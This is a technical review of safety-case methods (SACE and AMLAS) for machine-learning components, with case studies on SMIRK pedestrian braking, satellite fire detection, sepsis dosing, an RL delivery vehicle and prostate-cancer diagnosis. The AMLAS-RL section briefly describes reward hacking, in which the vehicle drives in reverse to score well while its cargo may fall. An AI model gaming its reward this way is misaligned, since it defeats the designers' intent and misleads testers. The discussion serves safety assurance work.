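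The Stage 3 pattern has a separate claim for each hazardous scenario, stating that meeting the concept sufficiently mitigates the scenario's risk. A reviewer can check these claims by looking for the requirement or limit that deals with each scenario. This will reveal listed scenarios that the concept fails to cover, but not scenarios missing from the list, which is why Stage 2 includes its own validation.

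### How a requirement passes down the design

SACE calls each level of the design a tier. In one example, tier 0 is the whole vehicle, and tier 1 consists of sensing, control and actuation (the parts that steer and brake). Tier 2 divides control into perception, decision and planning, and tier 3 divides perception into localisation, detection and prediction. The object detector is therefore three tiers below the vehicle.

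The requirement to keep a safe distance shows how this works. Suppose that two cars are travelling at v = 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The rear car takes t = 1 second to start braking and then slows by b = 5 metres per second every second. The front car can slow by B = 7.5. (All these figures are invented.) The gap that the rear car needs is

d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2B = 15 + 22.5 − 15 = 22.5 metres

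Engineers then divide the one second among the parts, perhaps 0.1 seconds for the sensors, 0.3 for perception, 0.2 for planning and 0.4 for the brakes. Each figure becomes a requirement on one part.

The SACE decomposition pattern has the same form at every tier. For each requirement, claim G5 is that the design at that tier addresses it. G5 has two possible supports, and the diagram marks the choice between them "at least 1 of 2":

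- G8: Evidence at this tier shows that the design satisfies the requirement.
- G9: The design at the next tier down addresses the requirement. The whole pattern then repeats one tier lower.

Alongside G5, the team always needs claim G6, that it has acceptably managed any hazardous failures that the design could introduce. (The accompanying text sends the reader from G9 back to strategy S2, but the strategy in this diagram is S3.)

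### Can a system requirement rest on component evidence alone?

As drawn, the pattern allows a team to choose G9 at every tier except the lowest and provide evidence only there. The claim about the safe distance would then depend on separate timing reports for the sensors, the perception software, the planning software and the brakes.

Suppose every part meets its time limit, but each runs on its own cycle, so a result sometimes waits for the next part to be ready. If these waits total 0.3 seconds, the car takes 1.3 seconds to start braking and needs a gap of 27 metres. With its planned gap of 22.5 metres, it would hit the car in front at about 24 km/h. Component tests cannot reveal this delay if each one starts timing when its part begins work, but tests of the whole car behind a braking vehicle could.

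Besides the component evidence, the pattern requires the team to argue in Stage 4 that the requirements at each tier capture the intent of those at the tier above. In this example that claim is false, because the division of the one second left out the waits, but a reviewer would have to notice the omission by reading the documents. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that some information always remains implicit when engineers divide a requirement, partly because later design decisions need details that nobody has yet. That is a good reason to test the assembled system as well.

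The text that accompanies the pattern encourages evidence at every tier but does not quite require it. Hawkins and colleagues say that the manufacturer's underlying safety process must include verification at each level of integration. In Stage 8, the team also creates a verification argument for each tier. But Hawkins and colleagues say only that a team "can" use G8 and G9 to support G5, and, at the start of Stage 8, that verification "may" take place at different tiers. SACE uses "shall" to mark required elements, and no "shall" statement in Stage 8 lists the whole system as a tier that the team must verify.

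The gap is most serious for teams that follow the 2025 account of AMLAS, in which Paterson and colleagues put system-level testing outside their scope and refer readers to SACE. Such a team could fill in every box in both sets of diagrams without ever testing the complete car. This is less likely under the 2021 AMLAS guidance, which includes system testing as Activity 16. Under either account, teams should make G8 compulsory for the vehicle and its sub-systems.

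The pattern also lets a team do the opposite and test the whole vehicle without making any argument about its parts. That would be unwise in any complex environment because, as Hawkins and colleagues recognise, testing cannot be exhaustive. Component evidence can cover many more conditions than a car will meet on a test track.

### Verification in Stage 8

The team can apply Stage 8's four activities to a sub-system or to the whole system, each time against the requirements for that tier.

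In Activity 28, the team chooses a verification strategy. It can use testing, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a model of the system always has a stated property) or both, and it must justify how the activities combine to give adequate verification. A proof covers every case in the formal model, but that model is a simplification, so Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with proofs and want teams to combine them with tests.

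For the safe distance, a team might prove that the planning software always issues a braking command within 0.2 seconds of receiving a report. It could then connect the real sensors and computer on a test rig and measure the time from camera image to command, which would include most of the waits. It could also drive the complete car behind a braking vehicle on a track. In the strategy, the team would explain that the proof covers every case in the model, the rig test checks how the parts work together, and the track test also includes the brakes and the road.

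Activity 29 produces the verification plan. It lists each test with the result that the system must achieve, and justifies the coverage in four respects:

- the safety requirements for that tier;
- the operating conditions, including combinations of them;
- the operating scenarios;
- edge cases, which are rare, hard-to-predict events that could cause serious harm.

The plan must also justify treating the test environment as representative of the real one. For a proof, it must explain why the stated properties are equivalent to the requirements and list the assumptions in the formal model. SACE does not specify how much coverage is enough. Hawkins and colleagues report that the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems makes the chosen level of coverage harder to justify.

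In Activity 30, the team carries out the plan and compares the results with the requirements. A log records who did what and when, any problems and how the team fixed them, and decisions made during testing.

Activity 31 turns this material into an argument under G8:

- G8.1: Testing shows that the design satisfies the requirement.
  - G8.3: The system passes the test cases.
  - G8.4: The test cases are sufficient for the operating context.
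  - G8.5: The testing is trustworthy.
    - G8.6: The test platform sufficiently represents the real one.
- G8.2: Formal verification shows that the design satisfies the requirement.
  - G8.7: The stated properties hold in the formal model.
  - G8.8: The analysis is sufficient.
    - G8.10: The properties capture the intent of the requirement.
    - G8.11: The model sufficiently represents the system and its environment.
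  - G8.9: The analysis is trustworthy.

A team fills in G8.1, G8.2 or both, depending on its strategy. In the testing branch, G8.6 covers only the platform, although the plan also has to justify the test environment. The simulator claim in the 2021 AMLAS pattern has the same weakness. G8.11 covers both the system and its environment, and a team that relies on simulation should widen G8.6 in the same way.

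### What changed in the 2026 revision

According to the change history, Stage 8 is the main change in version 1.1, with a few minor changes elsewhere. The decomposition pattern, including "at least 1 of 2", is the same in both versions.

| Part of Stage 8 | Version 1 (2022) | Version 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Choice of testing, formal verification or both | Also explains how the activities work together |
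| Verification plan | (none) | Planned tests and proofs, with reasons |
| Verification log | Planned tests and proofs, with reasons | What the team actually did, and problems it met |
| Argument about testing | Results, coverage, platform | Also trustworthiness of the testing |
| Argument about formal verification | Results, properties, model | Also trustworthiness of the analysis |

The most useful change in version 1.1 is that it separates the plan from the log. In 2022, Hawkins and colleagues put the planned activities in the log and did not specify a record of what happened during them. An assessor can now compare the plan with the log and ask why the team dropped a test or repeated it after a failure. Version 1.1 also requires teams that test in simulation to justify that their tools and models are valid enough for their claims.

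The renumbering left an error in version 1.1. The text still assigns G8.2 to testing and G8.6 to formal verification, as in version 1. In the new diagrams, G8.2 is the claim about formal verification and G8.6 is the claim about the test platform, so teams should follow the diagrams.

The revision adds no evidence that the method works. In version 1, Hawkins and colleagues promised to validate the process in the following months on case studies from several domains and add the details to the document. Version 1.1 omits that promise and contains no case studies, although its introduction still mentions planned ones.

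### The division of labour between SACE and AMLAS

Between them, the two methods cover most of the path from a hazard to a tested system, but not all of it.

| Task | SACE 1.1 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Find the system's hazards | Stage 2 | Takes as given |
| Set the system safety requirements | Stage 3 | Takes as given |
| Set sub-system requirements | Stage 4 | Takes as given |
| Set requirements on the ML component | Outside its stated scope | Stage 1, but assumes the result is right |
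| Develop and verify the model | Leaves to AMLAS | Stages 2 to 5 |
| Test the component on its real hardware | Leaves to AMLAS | Stage 6 |
| Test the sub-systems and system | Stage 8 | Stage 6 in 2021; outside its scope in 2025 |
| Manage safety after release | Outside its scope | Includes claims, without the evidence |

The first weak point is the step from a sub-system to a component, which falls between the scope of SACE and assumption A1.1 in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues continue their Stage 4 example down to the detection function inside perception, and they suggest in a note there that AMLAS be used for any component that uses machine learning. But neither method requires an argument for this step.

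The omission could be serious. Suppose a perception sub-system has a camera detector and a lidar, and may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The engineers allow each sensor to miss one pedestrian in 100, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. This multiplication is valid only if the two sensors miss people independently. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is wearing something that defeats both, the sub-system misses at least ten times as many people as it is allowed to. The AMLAS argument for the camera detector could still be sound, because that detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 100.

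Verifying the sub-system in Stage 8 could expose the problem, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Teams will be tempted to rely on the multiplication instead. Hawkins and colleagues warn in Stage 5 that redundant parts need to be diverse, and that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. The manufacturer's underlying safety process also has to look for common-cause failures. Teams can fix the problem by applying the Stage 4 pattern one tier further down, to the detector. The pattern's claim G4.3, that the lower requirements adequately capture the higher one, would then need evidence that the sensors fail independently, and that argument could replace A1.1.

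The team also has to decide where the AMLAS argument joins the SACE argument, because the SACE patterns don't include a place for it. The natural place is under G5 at the component's tier. G5 covers one requirement, while the top AMLAS claim, G1.1, covers all the requirements allocated to the component, so one AMLAS argument may support several G5 claims. The operating conditions in the two arguments have to match as well. If the operational domain model includes rain and the AMLAS description of the environment does not, G1.1 can be true without supporting G5.

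Information also has to pass from the component level to the system level. In Stage 6 of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues adapt HAZOP, a method that uses guide words to help engineers think of failures. For a perception component, "less" might mean that it detects fewer objects than are present, and "part of" that it detects only part of an object. They suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. The erroneous behaviour log from the 2021 AMLAS guidance would be an obvious source for this analysis, since it lists the model's known errors. SACE does not mention the log, so the two teams would have to arrange the exchange themselves.

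The period after release is the other weak point. G0 covers the system's entire operational life, but the activities in SACE end before the system enters service. The argument below G0 has branches for operation inside and outside the defined conditions, but none for changes over time. If a manufacturer retrains its pedestrian detector after two years, all the Stage 8 results describe the old version, and the pattern does not require new ones. AMLAS does not fill this gap, because neither account's pattern includes evidence for its claims about operation. A manufacturer could add a branch under G0 for managing safety in service, with rules for repeating the verification after each update. Without such a branch, it should limit G0 to the version it is releasing.

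York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument combines SACE and AMLAS in one larger scheme. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, including Hawkins and Paterson, set it out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). It uses SACE for the system in its setting and AMLAS for a model trained for a specific task. A manufacturer can defend its definition of "sufficiently safe" in an ethical argument above both. The scheme also extends to general-purpose AI models, which were not the main concern of AMLAS. A team that uses the BIG Argument still has to write the step from sub-system to component, because putting the methods under one top claim does not by itself supply it.

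## What did completed AMLAS safety cases show about integration?

The AMLAS patterns leave several gaps at integration, but few teams have published safety cases that show how much those gaps matter in practice. The five applications below come from driving, space and medicine. Only one, a system that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer, has run in its intended setting.

| System | Task of the ML component | Where it has run |
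|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Recognise pedestrians for emergency braking | Driving simulator |
| Wildfire alerts | Detect fires from a satellite | Simulated mission |
| AI Clinician | Suggest doses for patients with sepsis | Hospital records and an experiment with patient scenarios |
| AMLAS-RL vehicle | Steer a delivery vehicle | Simulator, with Stage 6 not carried out |
| Prostate-cancer system | Support diagnosis | Clinical trials and clinical use |

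There are probably other completed AMLAS safety cases. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that industries around the world use AMLAS, though its page links to only three example papers, on SMIRK, the wildfire system and the AI Clinician. Companies also have reasons to keep safety cases private. Industry partners in the SMIRK project were so reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

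SMIRK and AMLAS-RL follow the 2021 version of AMLAS. The wildfire and AI Clinician cases predate the 2025 article, and the prostate case came out in June 2025, the same month as the article's accepted manuscript. So none of the five provides evidence about the revised Stage 6.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

A group of Swedish researchers and companies built SMIRK over two years for the commercial driving simulator Pro-SiVIC, and released the software and safety case publicly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes both. The group chose ideal conditions so that it could complete the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

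The system safety requirement is that SMIRK must begin emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Two ML safety requirements follow. The component must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. It must also reject false detections that do not resemble its training data, to prevent ghost braking, which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian.

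The system works in five steps:

1. When the radar predicts such a collision, software passes on the latest camera image.
2. The detector, a neural network from the widely used YOLO family, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules discards physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
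5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

Steps 3 and 4 form what the team calls a safety cage. The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image by about 97 per cent and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned to do this only on training images, it rebuilds familiar shapes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

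The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the small differences between a pedestrian and a cone. The team therefore switched to the pixels inside the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This made the safeguard better at rejecting objects, but nothing in the final SMIRK architecture monitors the assumption of clear daylight.

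The safeguard has two other limits. It is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results on close-up images were unreliable. Also, once the safeguard has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images, because each scenario contains only one object.

### What the safeguard cost

The team generated its images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five simple shapes such as cones and spheres. It trained the networks on three of the figures (a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit) and a cylinder. It kept a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. Engineers who had no part in developing the model led the verification, using 208,884 images.

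| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages in the first two rows are of all images at that range, including some without a pedestrian, which is why the detector found 96.1 per cent even though it missed almost nobody.)

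The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. About half of its errors involved pyramids, and the rest involved children. With the autoencoder added, the component rejected every shape. Most of the few remaining errors were badly fitted boxes around distant children, for whom braking is still the right response.

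The component fails one of its written requirements, as the last row of the table shows, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, and the measured figure was 2.3 per cent. In the results, the team compares that figure with a limit of 3 per cent instead. The detector alone would have passed at either limit, but the component that includes the autoencoder passes only at 3 per cent.

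According to the published counts, the component exceeded the 7 per cent limit on misses for one of the three verification figures, the road worker. Adding the autoencoder turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of those were images of the worker. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the component missed the worker in roughly 9 per cent of them. The overall miss rate is only 3.2 per cent because the component missed the other two figures far less often.

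The team checked the requirements separately for children, whom it considered the most troublesome group, but not for the worker. The likely explanation is that the worker's clothes looked unlike anything in the training images, although the paper does not investigate this. People in unusual clothing are common on real roads.

The rule about permanent rejection makes such errors more serious in the car than they appear in a table of per-image results. The requirement on five-image sequences is useful because a system that misses a person once can usually recover a tenth of a second later. But SMIRK cannot recover if the autoencoder caused the miss, so if the autoencoder rejects the first image of the worker, the car will not brake for him at all.

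### Braking in the simulator

The team then tested the complete system. It defined 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, all of which would end in a collision if the car did not brake. It ran each scenario as written and again with random changes of up to 10 per cent in parameters such as speeds and distances.

SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it started braking at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds, and the team also recorded the randomised runs as successful. SMIRK took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52 to process an image, within the 100 milliseconds allowed by the requirement of 10 images a second.

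The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios:

- A pedestrian 40 km/h car: the person started 15 metres ahead, and the car had slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second when it hit them.
- A 58 km/h car: the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit them at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16.

Both crashes count as passes because the requirement is that SMIRK begins to brake. That is defensible when a person appears too close for any car to stop, but the second crash needs more explanation. If the car had braked as hard as in the first crash, it would have slowed to about 11 metres per second before the impact. Borg and colleagues write only that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed". The cause could be a delay in the simulated brakes or in the command, and integration testing is meant to find such faults. Neither crash appears in the team's log of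 erroneous behaviour, which covers people partly outside the camera's view, distant children and the autoencoder's trouble at close range.

The tests also cover less than the team believed. The team chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings would occur at least once, for example a child with a fast car. But six human figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can include at most 25 of them. The road worker never walks straight towards or straight away from the car, and he never appears with a car in the fastest speed range.

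This pedestrian appears in only four scenarios, or eight runs with the random changes. If the component had a 9 per cent chance of rejecting him on the first image, the chance of all eight runs succeeding would still be 0.91⁸, or about 47 per cent. Eight successful runs are therefore weak evidence that the problem found in the images does not affect the car. Even all 50 pedestrian runs would rule out only a failure rate above about 6 per cent, and only if they were a random sample of the conditions the car will meet.

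In the deployment argument, the team uses the safety cage as the evidence for two claims from the 2021 pattern: that the system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs, and that it responds acceptably to them. The system responds by not braking and leaving the human driver in control. This reduces ghost braking but can only increase the number of missed pedestrians. The argument would be stronger with a separate claim for each hazard, since the safety cage affects them in opposite ways.

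### What the SMIRK team concluded about AMLAS

The integration evidence supports only the claim that SMIRK usually brakes for the figures the team tried, on one simulated road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons the claim is this narrow. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but think the data management and deployment stages of AMLAS would change most. In earlier work, some of them ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

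The team also acknowledges weaknesses in its simulated world. The detector learns what to ignore from everything in a camera image that is not a pedestrian, but the simulator contains only what the team put there, and the scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. The detector needed images of cylinders in its training data before it could tell people from simple shapes. The radar model is crude, with one radar signature for all people and another for all shapes. The tests included no animals, road signs or litter, all of which a real system would meet.

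Two further limits concern the software around the model. SMIRK is written in Python, which is convenient for research but a poor choice for safety-critical software, so a real car would need a new implementation and new integration tests. SMIRK also works alone, whereas a modern car has many driver-assistance functions that share sensors and brakes. The team leaves open how the safety case would change if several of these worked together.

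"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe", which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, comments favourably on AMLAS. The method combined well with a draft of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, which covered the whole system while AMLAS focused on evidence about the ML component. The team could also build a first prototype before starting either process and still use what they had learned from it. But AMLAS requires 34 separate documents, and the safety case was large even for one pedestrian on an empty road. The paper describes the guidance as high-level, with the details left to each project.

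The team believes this was the first complete application of AMLAS without its inventors, although it invited them to give a workshop. The safety case is more valuable than a polished example because it is independent and open. The team published the counts, so anyone can recalculate the road worker's results, as they could not with most commercial safety cases.

### A simulated satellite mission

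The wildfire case was less independent because Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi, who helped to write AMLAS, also co-wrote the case. They published it in 2023 with Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect and one other co-author. According to Paterson and colleagues, it applies AMLAS in full to a satellite system that detects fires, and its argument centres on the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Ireland says on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy page that the company first applied AMLAS to a simulated mission and is now using it on other autonomous space technologies.

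The mission was simulated, so its deployment evidence can support claims only about the simulated satellite and its surroundings. A real launch would need more evidence. An alert that arrives hours late is as bad as a missed fire, so that evidence would have to include the whole delay from image to warning, including the time the satellite waits for contact with the ground.

The false-alert hazard also depends on how often fires occur. Suppose a satellite checks 10,000 patches of land a day, 10 of which are burning, and the detector finds nine out of ten fires and raises a false alert for one in 100 clear patches (all figures invented). It sends 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, so the fire service would soon ignore it. On a test set where half the patches are burning, the same detector produces 90 true alerts for every false one. Integration tests need a realistic share of clear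 land because that share affects how the fire service will treat the alerts.

### When the model's actions change its inputs

The method assumes that a team can collect its test data in advance, which is reasonable for a fire or pedestrian detector. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's actions affect what it encounters next. A controller that steers a little too far left will see a different scene a moment later and may then make a worse decision. Testing it on separate examples would miss errors that build up this way.

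*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The researchers, who include Hawkins, all work at York. The main change in their version, AMLAS-RL, is in Stage 3, where the project team writes three plans instead of assembling three sets of data. The plans describe, in turn, how the model will train, how the developers will test it, and how an independent group will verify it. The developers do not see the verification plan.

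The running example is a wheeled delivery vehicle in a simulator. It takes 48 range readings as input and sets the speed of its two wheels. It must reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 time steps, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones that might damage its cargo. In training, it gains reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

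The verifiers ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. They also used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, and calculated the same quantities from the model.

| Result | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
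| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3. Targeted testing was useful here because random starts alone would not have revealed these failures.

Even for the requirements that passed, the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8 per cent is about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. The requirement on unsafe zones allows at most 20 steps there in each mission, but the table gives averages. If half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 31 steps, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would break the limit. The formulas for the mathematical model also appear to swap the labels for "reached the goal"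 and "hit the obstacle", so that, as printed, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results look sensible, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check.

Since the vehicle failed verification, Imrie and colleagues did not carry out Stage 6, but they describe what it would involve, following the structure of the 2021 guidance. The test scenarios would cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, because the requirements on the driving component do not mention the condition of the goods. The log of erroneous behaviour would record sequences of states and actions so engineers could trace a crash to the decision that led to it. They might then add a shield, software that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

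The tests would also check for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. In one example, the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It reaches its goal and avoids the obstacle, so it could pass every test in Stage 5, but its cargo might fall off. Only a test with the cargo on board would be likely to expose this.

Imrie and colleagues say that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, but this is true only because both exist only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot trained in simulation. They also mention a 2024 safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical vehicle platform. That safety case is a partial example of work outside simulation because it used only three of the AMLAS stages, applied after the component was built.

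Medicine is harder because no comparable simulator of a patient exists. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston from 2001 to 2012. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of each treatment.

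These records show what happened after the dose a doctor chose. If the AI Clinician would have recommended twice as much fluid, nobody knows how that patient would have responded, and the next four hours of the record no longer apply. Replaying old cases can reveal recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that following the system's advice for several days is safe.

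Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, started from the clinical dangers and defined four hazards in sepsis treatment. Paterson and colleagues report that the scoping and requirements stages were significantly challenging because the condition and the hospital setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe and how the model's advice could contribute to them. They then turned these conclusions into specific requirements and constraints, some of which applied to the model's training.

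That is useful evidence about Stages 1 to 4, but it does not test the system in a ward. A separate experiment used 24 patient scenarios to study how the recommendations affect prescribing. Experts chose twelve of these to include cases where the system agreed with the doctors in the records about both treatments and cases where it agreed about only one. This is closer to testing integration because it includes the person who makes the final decision. It still does not show what happens when a tired doctor is working at night with several patients and a screen full of old readings.

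### What hospital use added

Of the five systems, only the prostate-cancer system has evidence from its intended setting. Pathologists diagnose this cancer by examining thin slices of biopsy tissue, and the software analyses images of the slices. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) starts with a product that a regulator has already approved, which is the point where a manufacturer's work usually ends.

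They argue that approval may not be enough. It gives confidence in how the manufacturer developed the system, but new hazardous events can arise from how a hospital fits the system into its procedures or uses it with other systems, and these events are hard to predict during development. The correct diagnosis with an under-annotated tissue map was one such event.

The missing marks matter only when a person uses them, for instance to judge how much of the sample is cancerous or where to look more closely. Testing the model on stored images does not involve such a person. Jia and colleagues propose a way to keep assuring the safety of the approved system while hospitals use it. The 2021 pattern includes no evidence for that part of the argument.

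*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) presents a larger set of results on this kind of software. It covers the Articulate Pro study, in which three specialist NHS centres in England used a commercial AI system on live cases. Clare Verrill, who led the study, and Kieron White, who took part, also co-wrote the safety case. It is unclear whether the study used the software covered by the safety case, so its results may not apply directly.

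Pathologists reported 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases with help from the AI. In some of these cases, the pathologist made a diagnosis first and then saw the AI's result. Seeing the result prompted a review that changed the diagnosis or the grade of the cancer in 21 of 386 patients (5.4 per cent). In five of them (1.3 per cent), the change could have affected treatment. Other pathologists used the AI while reading the slices, and this significantly reduced the average time to produce a report.

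The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the study as evidence that hospitals can use AI safely for this diagnosis. The figures are encouraging and are much better evidence about deployment than a simulation, but they mainly measure benefit and speed. Some of the changed diagnoses may not have been corrections, and five patients are too few to estimate the share precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 per cent. As in any supervised trial, the cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed would also need an independent check.

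The two ways of working also carry different risks, even with the same model, computer and images. In the staged approach, the pathologist commits to a diagnosis before seeing the tissue map, so an incomplete map can do only limited harm. A pathologist who sees the map from the start may look mainly at the marked areas and never examine the cancer outside them. This method is also faster, so a busy laboratory has a reason to prefer it. A hospital that switches to it from the staged approach should treat the change as a new deployment, with its own hazard analysis and tests.

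## Can a model meet its requirements and the hazard remain?

A model can meet all its requirements while the hazard behind them remains. The residual gap is what a team still has to show about the hazard at that point. Both accounts of AMLAS contain examples detailed enough to estimate the size of this gap roughly. The limits in the requirements come from those accounts, but the speeds, sign counts and tolerances used to apply them to a road are illustrative.

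### Missed signs

In the 2025 article, SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 173 frames. SR1 therefore allows the detector to miss about nine frames per sign on average.

If misses in different frames are independent, they hardly matter, because the probability of missing a sign in all 173 frames is 0.05¹⁷³, or about 1 in 10²²⁵.

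If the misses cluster completely, the detector finds 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, which also gives 95 per cent. Suppose the car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and one missed sign in that distance is tolerable (both figures are illustrative). The detector then meets SR1 but misses 25 signs, 25 times the tolerable number.

Real misses fall between these extremes, depending on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent from one moment to the next. Errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car are not independent, because the surface is still there in the next frame. A faded stop sign would have the same effect. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, can turn a single error into a complete cluster of misses, because it permanently ignores any object that its safeguard has rejected once.

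Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used an error model that covers the cases in between. The detector switches at random between finding an object and missing it. The model has two settings, the share of time spent in each state and the average time before a switch. For the stop sign, if the detector misses 5 per cent of frames and its gaps last L frames on average, the probability that it loses a sign completely is

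P = 0.05 × (1 − 1/L)¹⁷²

The first factor is the probability that the detector is in a gap when the sign comes within range. The second is the probability that this gap lasts through the other 172 frames.

| Average gap | Signs lost completely, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| About one frame (independent misses) | practically none |
| 1 second | 0.07 |
| 2 seconds | 1.4 |
| 5 seconds | 8 |
| 10 seconds | 14 |
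| The whole approach | 25 |

Every row satisfies SR1, but gaps that average about 1.8 seconds already use up the whole tolerance of one sign in 500.

Piazzoni and colleagues fed errors of this kind to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator where the car followed another vehicle to a red light. Once the car detected the vehicle about 75 per cent of the time, more frequent detection brought little further benefit. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. The 75 per cent figure comes from one driving system in simulation and may not apply to other cars, but the result supports measuring the length of gaps as well as the detection rate.

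SR1 permits a worse case than complete loss. Suppose that the detector finds some faded signs only in the last 15 metres, and that the brakes act one second after detection. The car is then about a metre from the line when it starts to slow. Only 81 per cent of the frames in each of these approaches are misses, so the 5 per cent allowance covers 31 signs out of 500 instead of 25. Recordings from real drives can also overstate the detector's performance, since a car that waits at the line for three seconds adds 90 frames of a large, clear sign.

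A requirement on whole approaches to a sign would close most of this gap. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after the same one-second delay, it needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The team could therefore require the detector to recognise at least 499 signs in 500 before the car is 33 metres away, and use the design of the decision software to set how many frames count as recognition.

Testers would then have to count signs rather than frames. By the calculation used for integration tests, the detector must handle about 1,500 different signs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails on fewer than one sign in 500. The approaches to those signs contain about 260,000 frames but provide only 1,500 independent observations.

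### False detections

SR2 requires the probability of detecting a nonexistent stop sign to be less than 1 per cent in each frame. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector just under the limit could report almost 1,080 false signs in an hour of driving on roads with no stop signs. A car that braked for each of them would be unusable. Controlling this hazard therefore depends on the software that receives the detections.

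Suppose this software acts only on a sign that it detects in five consecutive frames. If false detections are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, and the car brakes for a nonexistent sign about once in 93,000 hours.

But the 2025 article's examples of things a detector might mistake for stop signs, trees and advertising boards, stay in view. If each false sign lasts three seconds, the same 1,080 detections form 12 episodes an hour, all of which pass the five-frame rule.

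The danger of these episodes depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) examined recorded driving on German motorways and found that a false alarm had to last more than one second to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, a one-second alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. This is reassuring about brief errors on motorways, but the analysis covered only cars following each other in a lane. A stop-sign detector would also have to work in towns, where cars follow more closely and someone may be cycling behind.

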